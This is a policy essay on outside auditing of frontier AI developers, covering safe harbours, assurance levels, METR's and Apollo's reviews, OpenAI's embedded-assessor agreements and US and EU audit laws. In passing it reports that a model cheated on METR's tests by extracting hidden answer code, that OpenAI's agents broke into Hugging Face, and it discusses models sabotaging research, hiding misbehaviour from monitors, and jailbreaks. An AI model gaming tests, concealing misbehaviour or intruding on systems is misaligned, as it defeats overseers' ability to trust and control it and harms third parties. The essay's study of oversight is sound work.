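Much security research is legally risky because testing another company's system may mean accessing it without permission, which is a crime in the United States. Even a contract may not protect testers from arrest. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two penetration testers whom the state's courts had hired to test a courthouse's security. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

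In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which means testing a system to find or fix a flaw while taking care to avoid harm. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. Many companies reduce the remaining legal risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules.

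These protections fit AI badly. Stealing a password from an AI company's server and reporting the hole is plainly security research, but it is less clear whether trying to make a chatbot encourage self-harm counts. In April 2025, Longpre found that most AI flaws outside traditional security had no safe harbour, no established reporting system and little prospect of a reward, though OpenAI and Anthropic had started some bounties. People who found such flaws usually kept quiet, emailed one company or posted on social media.

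None of these works well. One trick may defeat the safeguards of several companies' models, so emailing one company leaves the others exposed, and a public post also informs people who want to misuse the trick. Longpre proposes a standard form that would reach every company affected.

A provider cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal, because both may send the same request for a nerve agent recipe. Researchers could register in advance and use marked accounts, but the provider might then treat those accounts differently. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours only for people who follow established good practice, so that carelessness is still punished.

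A promise not to sue also protects researchers less in AI than in ordinary software. An antivirus tester can run the product on their own computer, whether or not the vendor approves. Most leading AI services run on the provider's computers, where the provider can see the queries and close the account. A useful safe harbour therefore has to protect a researcher's access too. Some AI companies give selected assessors much deeper access under private agreements, but those agreements don't help an independent researcher who has found something alarming.

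### When there is no line of code to fix

The comparison with computer security works best for the software around an AI model. If an agent can read files it should not see, a tester can show the problem, the provider can fix the permissions and the tester can test again. Bounties, penetration tests and 90-day deadlines suit this kind of fault.

When the problem is a tendency in the model itself, there may be no line of code to correct, because the behaviour comes from many numbers set during training. If an assessor finds that a model sometimes invents results when it cannot finish a task, the provider can retrain it until it passes the assessor's examples, but the model may still invent results in situations that nobody tested. Bloomberg Law reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a public share sale, conceded that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

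This also complicates disclosure. A researcher who gives a software company 90 days can usually expect a fix, but an AI company may have only a partial one by then. If the model's weights are available for download, the company cannot update the copies people already have.

Security engineers assume that some attacks will succeed, so they limit what an intruder can reach. An AI assessor could likewise assume that a model will misbehave and test whether the provider's monitoring and restrictions would contain it. This test would be useful even if the provider had not located the tendency to misbehave inside the model. However, the assessor would still have to be able to imagine, or get a model to attempt, the kinds of misbehaviour that a capable system might come up with.

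Customer demand is also less reliable when someone other than the customer gets hurt. A company that buys a customer service agent will pay for evidence that it won't leak data, but has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model would help a stranger build a weapon. Cheap internet-connected cameras have posed the same problem for computer security. In 2016, criminals used default passwords to take over huge numbers of cameras and other devices, then used them in an attack that made Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for many people. The cameras still worked, so their owners had little reason to demand better ones. In 2024, Britain made it illegal to sell such devices with easily guessed default passwords.

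## Outside assessors inside AI companies

A few organisations test the most capable AI models before release, and in 2026 some began working inside AI companies' offices. Unlike an antivirus laboratory, which can buy the product it tests, these assessors need the company's permission, because unreleased models and their training records are on the company's computers.

### Who the assessors are and who funds them

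METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies what AI models can do and whether people could lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work. The companies give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure and sell AI use. METR uses the tokens for its own research as well as for evaluations.

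METR has no fee to lose by giving an honest fail, so R in the inequality for a false pass looks low. But a company that disliked a report could stop giving METR access, which METR needs to assess an unreleased model.

The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that METR is too close to Anthropic's leaders. METR grew out of a research group led by Paul Christiano, a former colleague and housemate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Such ties are worth disclosing, but METR's reviews of Anthropic, described below, are tough. The bigger risk may be that people with similar backgrounds worry about the same dangers and overlook the same problems.

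Apollo Research looks for models that appear to share their developers' goals while secretly pursuing different ones. Its *18-month update* (2024) reports that Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before release that year and published its own paper alongside OpenAI's system card. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists two results from 5 February 2026. Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models and outperformed the human baselines, and Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Assessors need to be able to decline, because otherwise a company can present an inconclusive test as a clean result.

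Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models. In its current work at OpenAI, it also evaluates the company's own tests. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing, and says that payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. That removes the most direct incentive to report good results, but an assessor may still want another contract.

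The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, so they do not need the companies' money, but they do need the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the two bodies found safety problems that developers fixed before release, but they doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because public agencies struggle to hire and keep enough specialists.

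Brundage and colleagues also found that assessors depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. As of December 2025, most had only the access any customer has. The few with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the assessors back.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit based on two weeks of queries and one based on two years inside the company can both end with "we found no serious problem". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such audits apart.

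| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Some mistakes in the company's claims about that system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' internals, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | More mistakes, including in how the company manages risk |
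| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, and anything else that worries the auditor | Subtle mistakes and some deliberate deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making | Active attempts to deceive the auditor |

An audit's AAL describes how much confidence the audit deserves, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could show with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

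Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could become practical by the middle of the year. The two highest levels still need new technical methods, such as ways to account for all of a company's computing. Until these methods exist, an auditor can catch honest mistakes much more reliably than fraud.

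The higher levels cover the whole company because a sound audit of one product can miss the main danger. A company may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a much more capable model that only its staff use. It may also have excellent filters on its service but protect the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could copy the weights and run the model without filters.

Assessors are also trying to agree on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers assessors' independence, their access and the openness of their reports. The standard is voluntary, so it helps most if assessors refuse work that falls short of it; otherwise a company can hire an assessor who accepts weaker terms.

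Outside testing is harder to arrange because companies want to keep their models secret and assessors want to keep their questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts would make it harder for a company to tune its product for the test, as the antivirus laboratories accused Tencent of doing. The assessor still has to check that the tested model is the one customers get. Miles Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical "signatures" of the two. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing.

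### GPT-5.6 Sol: a test without a usable result

METR's 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows what an assessor can learn with the sort of access AAL-1 describes. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without its usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The company also answered a questionnaire about its safety practices.

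METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating was so frequent that the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted it.

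| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR said it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

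It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The conclusion was probably right, but it was less independent than a successful measurement would have been.

OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved during use inside the company. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI was catching cheating and concealment, it would probably have caught something worse. By the same reasoning, a later model that seemed much better behaved might worry METR more, because it might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish good behaviour from hidden misbehaviour, and that an assessor would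 need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so.

METR notes at the start of the report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

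METR deserves credit for this candour, but readers cannot take the absence of a damaging report as good news, since the company could have blocked it. Companies have even more control over findings published in their system cards. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it includes assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant" and has the final say on what they contain.

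### Reviewing Anthropic's own arguments

METR does a different kind of work for Anthropic. The company writes a report arguing that the risk from its models is acceptable, and METR judges whether the evidence supports the argument. Anthropic's safety policy does not firmly promise such reviews, but says the company will "work towards a practice of" seeking them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

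In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and then a revised version. METR reviewed both and promised to update its review if changes to the public text affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a company could get a favourable review and then edit the report.

The review METR published in May was harsher. It found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger that AI might take over AI research and speed it up. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the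 possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, and that METR did not examine whether leaving it out was appropriate.

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, was 186 pages long. It raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese news site ITmedia, and covered an unreleased model as well as a public one. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR's review challenged the report's methods but affirmed its conclusion.

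METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July. It attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and only secondarily to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

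A low risk rating may reflect good safeguards or weak capabilities. If safeguards keep the risk low, it may stay low when the next model arrives, but if weak capabilities keep it low, it will rise as the models improve, even if the safeguards don't fail. A reader who sees only the rating won't know which to expect.

### What METR found at Anthropic in November

On 5 November METR published a deeper study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For about 11 weeks, Anthropic had given METR internal data and let it interview staff.

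METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on one index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, and was confident that faster growth in computing for training was not the cause. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

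Some of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. Brundage and colleagues describe this problem, in which an audit of a company's visible products misses what matters most.

Other evidence was weaker. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, and METR had itself criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey. Progress had also only doubled, so either the staff were overestimating or most of the work they sped up was not what limited the company's progress.

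METR separately found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

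The public cannot check all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about.

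That is a serious reason, and publishing everything would probably have been a mistake. But withholding some of the material means that readers have to trust METR's judgment, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's. A second assessor with the same access could back-check the work by repeating part of the analysis and saying publicly whether it agreed. Anthropic would not have to reveal anything more to its competitors.

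### The promise of employee-like access

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

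On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his phrase, "employee-like access".

In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The assessors could not disclose what it had removed. OpenAI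 said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments. It wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors would check whether the evidence was sound and staff had followed the conditions in the argument. Companies would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

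### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI then signed agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as a pilot, with protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Zvi quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
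| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training that rewards a model for success at tasks | One training run, with a second assessment still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

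Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results and records of behaviour its monitors have flagged. This is far more than METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. The assessment resembles AAL-2 in some respects, but it covers one kind of risk and not the whole company.

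METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing and examine saved versions of the model from different points in training. That could reveal when an unwanted behavior appeared, which a test of the finished model could not. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower.

OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact something only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions. For example, if Apollo concluded that OpenAI would detect most misbehaviour, but added that the company had removed the only evidence about its newest model, a reader would know to be cautious.

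### Choosing who talks to the assessors

OpenAI approves in advance which of its employees may talk to Apollo's assessors. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can ask to talk to more people, and OpenAI says it has a process for confirming things they have learned informally.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline. Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for a record of the skipped check and publish that, or it can ask OpenAI to confirm the statement formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

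This rule makes some sense, because an employee can be wrong or have a grudge. A financial auditor would also want more than one person's word, but would not usually let the client choose the witnesses. An engineer who is not on the list, and could speak only with the company's knowledge, may well keep quiet.

None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, considers this a glaring omission because access would let assessors see what employees tell one another. Von Arx also thinks interviews help outsiders find their own blind spots. An assessor can request a document only if it suspects the document exists, and a casual remark often raises that suspicion.

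In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. A company has to be able to exclude someone who might steal its secrets, but without a way to appeal to an outside body, it could use the same power to exclude a stubborn investigator.

### Why three researchers lost their jobs

Employees' willingness to talk also depends on what has happened to colleagues who talked. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

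OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

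The public record does not settle who is right, and the accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to explain a company's systems to outsiders could share more than the rules allow while trying in good faith to do that job well. Whichever account is correct, anyone at OpenAI who is asked to help an assessor now has reason to wonder how much they can safely say. The company could reduce this worry by stating in advance what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

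David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at around the same time and said that leading AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, as Zvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson's main complaint was about culture, which assessors cannot judge from saved models and training logs. None of the four agreements makes culture the subject of the assessment.

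### Goodfire as helper and assessor

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for the findings, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

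This work is useful and may improve OpenAI's models more than a critical report would, but it is harder to call independent validation. Zvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work, which would make it a first-party check in ISO/IEC's terms. If Goodfire helps fix a model and then reports that the model is well aligned, it will be judging its own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Zvi describes. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. It is evidently not desperate to please OpenAI, but its owners know that OpenAI may want to buy it one day. If staying on good terms raised the chance of a $5 billion sale by just one percentage point, that could be worth up to $50 million to them, probably far more than any assessment fee. R in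 the inequality can therefore be large even if the assessor charges nothing.

OpenAI's announcement lists Goodfire among the four independent assessors. OpenAI could solve most of this problem by calling Goodfire a research partner and leaving the other three to judge alignment.

### Does this keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI says it is starting with limited agreements because embedded assessments have no established standards yet and because it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the assessors are getting access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges that AI companies signed in September.

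Companies also worry, reasonably, that assessors could take secrets to a rival, since the same few organisations work with several competing developers. In the summer pilot, OpenAI dealt with this by accompanying the researchers on site and lending them devices that never left the building.

Korbak says the November terms show that Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. By Balesni's account, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week Balesni left OpenAI, although Altman had already promised them much more. Nathan Calvin, another critic, calls METR's scope extremely narrow but considers the four projects reasonable collaborations and a good first step if broader ones follow.

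The critics are right about the wording of the promise. An employee can usually speak to colleagues without an approved list, read at least some internal messages and stay longer than six weeks. In its October proposal, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, which is a more precise version of what Altman seemed to offer.

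The security argument justifies some of the gap. It explains the supervised devices and why OpenAI reads reports before publication, but it is a less convincing reason for OpenAI to choose the interviewees. The assessors already see unreleased models and training data, so interviewing one more engineer would add little to the risk of a leak, especially as OpenAI can still redact the report.

The agreements are too new to judge by what the assessors have found. A good test will come when an assessor wants to publish something embarrassing to the company, or asks to investigate a problem outside its agreed scope.

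The six questions show how the arrangements differ.

| Question | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR at Anthropic, November | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | METR chose the tests, and OpenAI's framework set the danger threshold. | METR chose its methods, and there was no pass mark. | OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope. |
| Who chooses the assessor? | OpenAI. | Anthropic. | OpenAI, often down to the individual researchers. |
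| Who pays? | METR's donors, with access from OpenAI. | METR's donors, with access and data from Anthropic. | METR takes no fee, and OpenAI supplies computing to Apollo and Transluce. |
| What may the assessor see? | The model, its reasoning and the company's answers to questions. | Internal data and staff interviews. | Selected models, records and staff. |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on private information. | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions. | The assessors, subject to OpenAI's redactions and other limits. |
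| Who must act on the result? | OpenAI decides. | Anthropic decides. | OpenAI decides. |

The greatest progress has been on the fourth question. An assessor who can examine training data and unreleased models can find problems that querying a public chatbot would never reveal. The way assessors are chosen has hardly changed, and a company that dislikes its assessors can decline to renew their agreements.

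Zvi also points out that none of OpenAI's four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which many people would consider an auditor's main job. Even if Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitoring works well, the public won't know whether managers listen when it raises an alarm a week before a launch.

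## Laws, pledges and proposals for checking AI

OpenAI and Anthropic chose which assessors to give access and what to show them. A law could take some of those choices away from the companies, but as of December 2026 no US law in force requires developers of the most capable models to have an outside audit. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license private assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Europe, a code of practice calls on developers of the most capable general-purpose models to use external evaluators.

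| Question | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act (IVO assessments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No. | Yes, with audits from 2028. | The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is law. | Not yet, because it is only a bill. |
| Who sets the standard? | Each company. | Each company writes its own safety framework, within an outline in the act. | Each company, within limits set by the code. | Congress and the Commerce Department. |
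| Who chooses the assessor? | The company. | The company. | The company. | The company, from licensed IVOs. |
| Who pays? | The company. | The company, which may not tie the fee to the result. | Usually the company. | The company. |
| What may the assessor see? | Not specified. | All materials "reasonably necessary". | Enough for a sound evaluation. | Unredacted records, staff and systems. |
| Who controls publication? | The company. | The company must publish the report but can redact it. | The company reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get a summary. | The government gets the report when the company does, and the public gets a redacted copy. |
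| Who must act on the result? | The company, with a board committee watching. | The company, which the state can fine for breaking its own framework. | The company, which the European Commission can fine or order to withdraw a model. | The company, whose model the Commerce Secretary can suspend in an emergency. |

### A promise to hire auditors by New Year

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four promises. Each company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will also check the monitoring, and an independent committee of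 the board will receive all their reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, as the National Law Review points out. It names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no penalty for breaking a promise. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an independent audit might still face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, but a breach of such a vague promise would be hard to prove.

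*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). There is no deadline for an auditor to finish.

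A company therefore has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor will check. An auditor hired early can usefully point out gaps, but if it also helps write the controls, it will be checking its own work. Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, raises the same worry and adds that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord doesn't define independence.

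The auditor's task is also rather narrow. The auditor has to determine whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A filter built to block ten phrases works as intended if it blocks those ten, even if an eleventh phrase gets a user the same dangerous answer.

The board committee is the most promising part of the accord because it resembles the committees that hire auditors at US public companies. However, under the accord it only receives reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems. The companies could also let it hire the auditor and set the fee, at no extra cost.

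### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. From 2028, each developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and hire a third party every year to check that it has complied.

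The act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules would stop a developer from hiring a firm that it partly owns or offering a bonus for a clean report. The act still allows an auditor to rely on the developer for future contracts. An auditor that charges $500,000 a year and hopes to keep the client for another four years could lose $2 million in fees by annoying it.

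Illinois also lacks most of the separations that Congress imposed on accountants after Enron. An auditor may sell consulting to the company it audits and keep the same client indefinitely, and the company's managers can hire it without involving the board. But the auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

While Illinois's bill on powerful AI models was in committee, the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then amended the bill to require auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of such models. But Illinois will not license auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

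The act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer can make them read the materials on its premises and restrict note-taking. The act does not mention interviews, so a developer could argue that its staff need not talk to the auditor. This matters because OpenAI tightly controls who may speak to Apollo. The FRONTIER Act has an almost identical audit clause that adds "records, personnel, systems", and Illinois could copy those three words.

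Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer makes the redactions, and the state also gets the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The act does exempt any unredacted report held by the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one. Without one, officials can't tell whether the developer removed trade secrets or information that was merely embarrassing.

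Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include skipping the audit and breaking the developer's own framework, so a critical audit gives the state's attorney general evidence for a case. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the act covers, and a bad report does not stop a release. A developer can also make the audit easier by promising less in its framework. The main protection against this is publication of the framework, which lets critics compare it with other companies' frameworks.

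### The European duty and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Most of the leading Western developers signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the act.

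Signatories promise to test a model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. The code broadly defines independent evaluators as those who do not depend on the company for money or management and who reach their conclusions free of its control. This definition goes further than the Illinois rule. On a strict reading, it would exclude an assessor that gets most of its income from one developer, even if neither owns shares in the other.

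A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it also gives companies an incentive not to search thoroughly.

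The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, or 200 times the largest Illinois fine for a single violation.

### A market in licensed verifiers

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a very low chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Private organisations apply for a licence by explaining how they would test for those outcomes. They compete for AI companies as clients, and the government can take away an organisation's licence if its clients turn out to be unsafe.

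Supporters argue that legislators and agencies know less about AI than the companies do, and that rules written in advance soon go out of date. Competing private verifiers, they say, could improve their methods every few months without a new law. The policy writer Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, proposed a version in which companies volunteer for certification. In return, they would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, as *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

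California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have offered a similar bargain by giving developers a shield against lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed in 2026. Its serious weakness was that a lenient certificate would have let an unsafe model onto the market and made it harder for people the model hurt to get compensation.

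Connecticut's more cautious pilot became law in the spring of 2026. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and companies can choose whether to use them. A certificate would help a company in court but not protect it completely, according to the Institute for Law & AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

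The evidence supports competition less than any other part of the model. When a second vehicle tester opened in parts of Chile, the existing testers passed more cars, and the growth of a third credit rating agency may have made ratings more generous. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would compete in the same way if AI companies chose them. Hadfield proposes that the government judge IVOs by their results, but this works badly for rare disasters.

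Suppose two IVOs each certify five AI services for five years, or 25 service-years per IVO. The careful one passes only services with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, while the lenient one accepts a 1% chance. The chance that no client causes a catastrophe in that time is 97.5% for the careful IVO (0.999²⁵) and 78% for the lenient one (0.99²⁵). The government would therefore most likely see two perfect records, and it would have to repeat some of the IVOs' tests to tell them apart.

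### The FRONTIER Act

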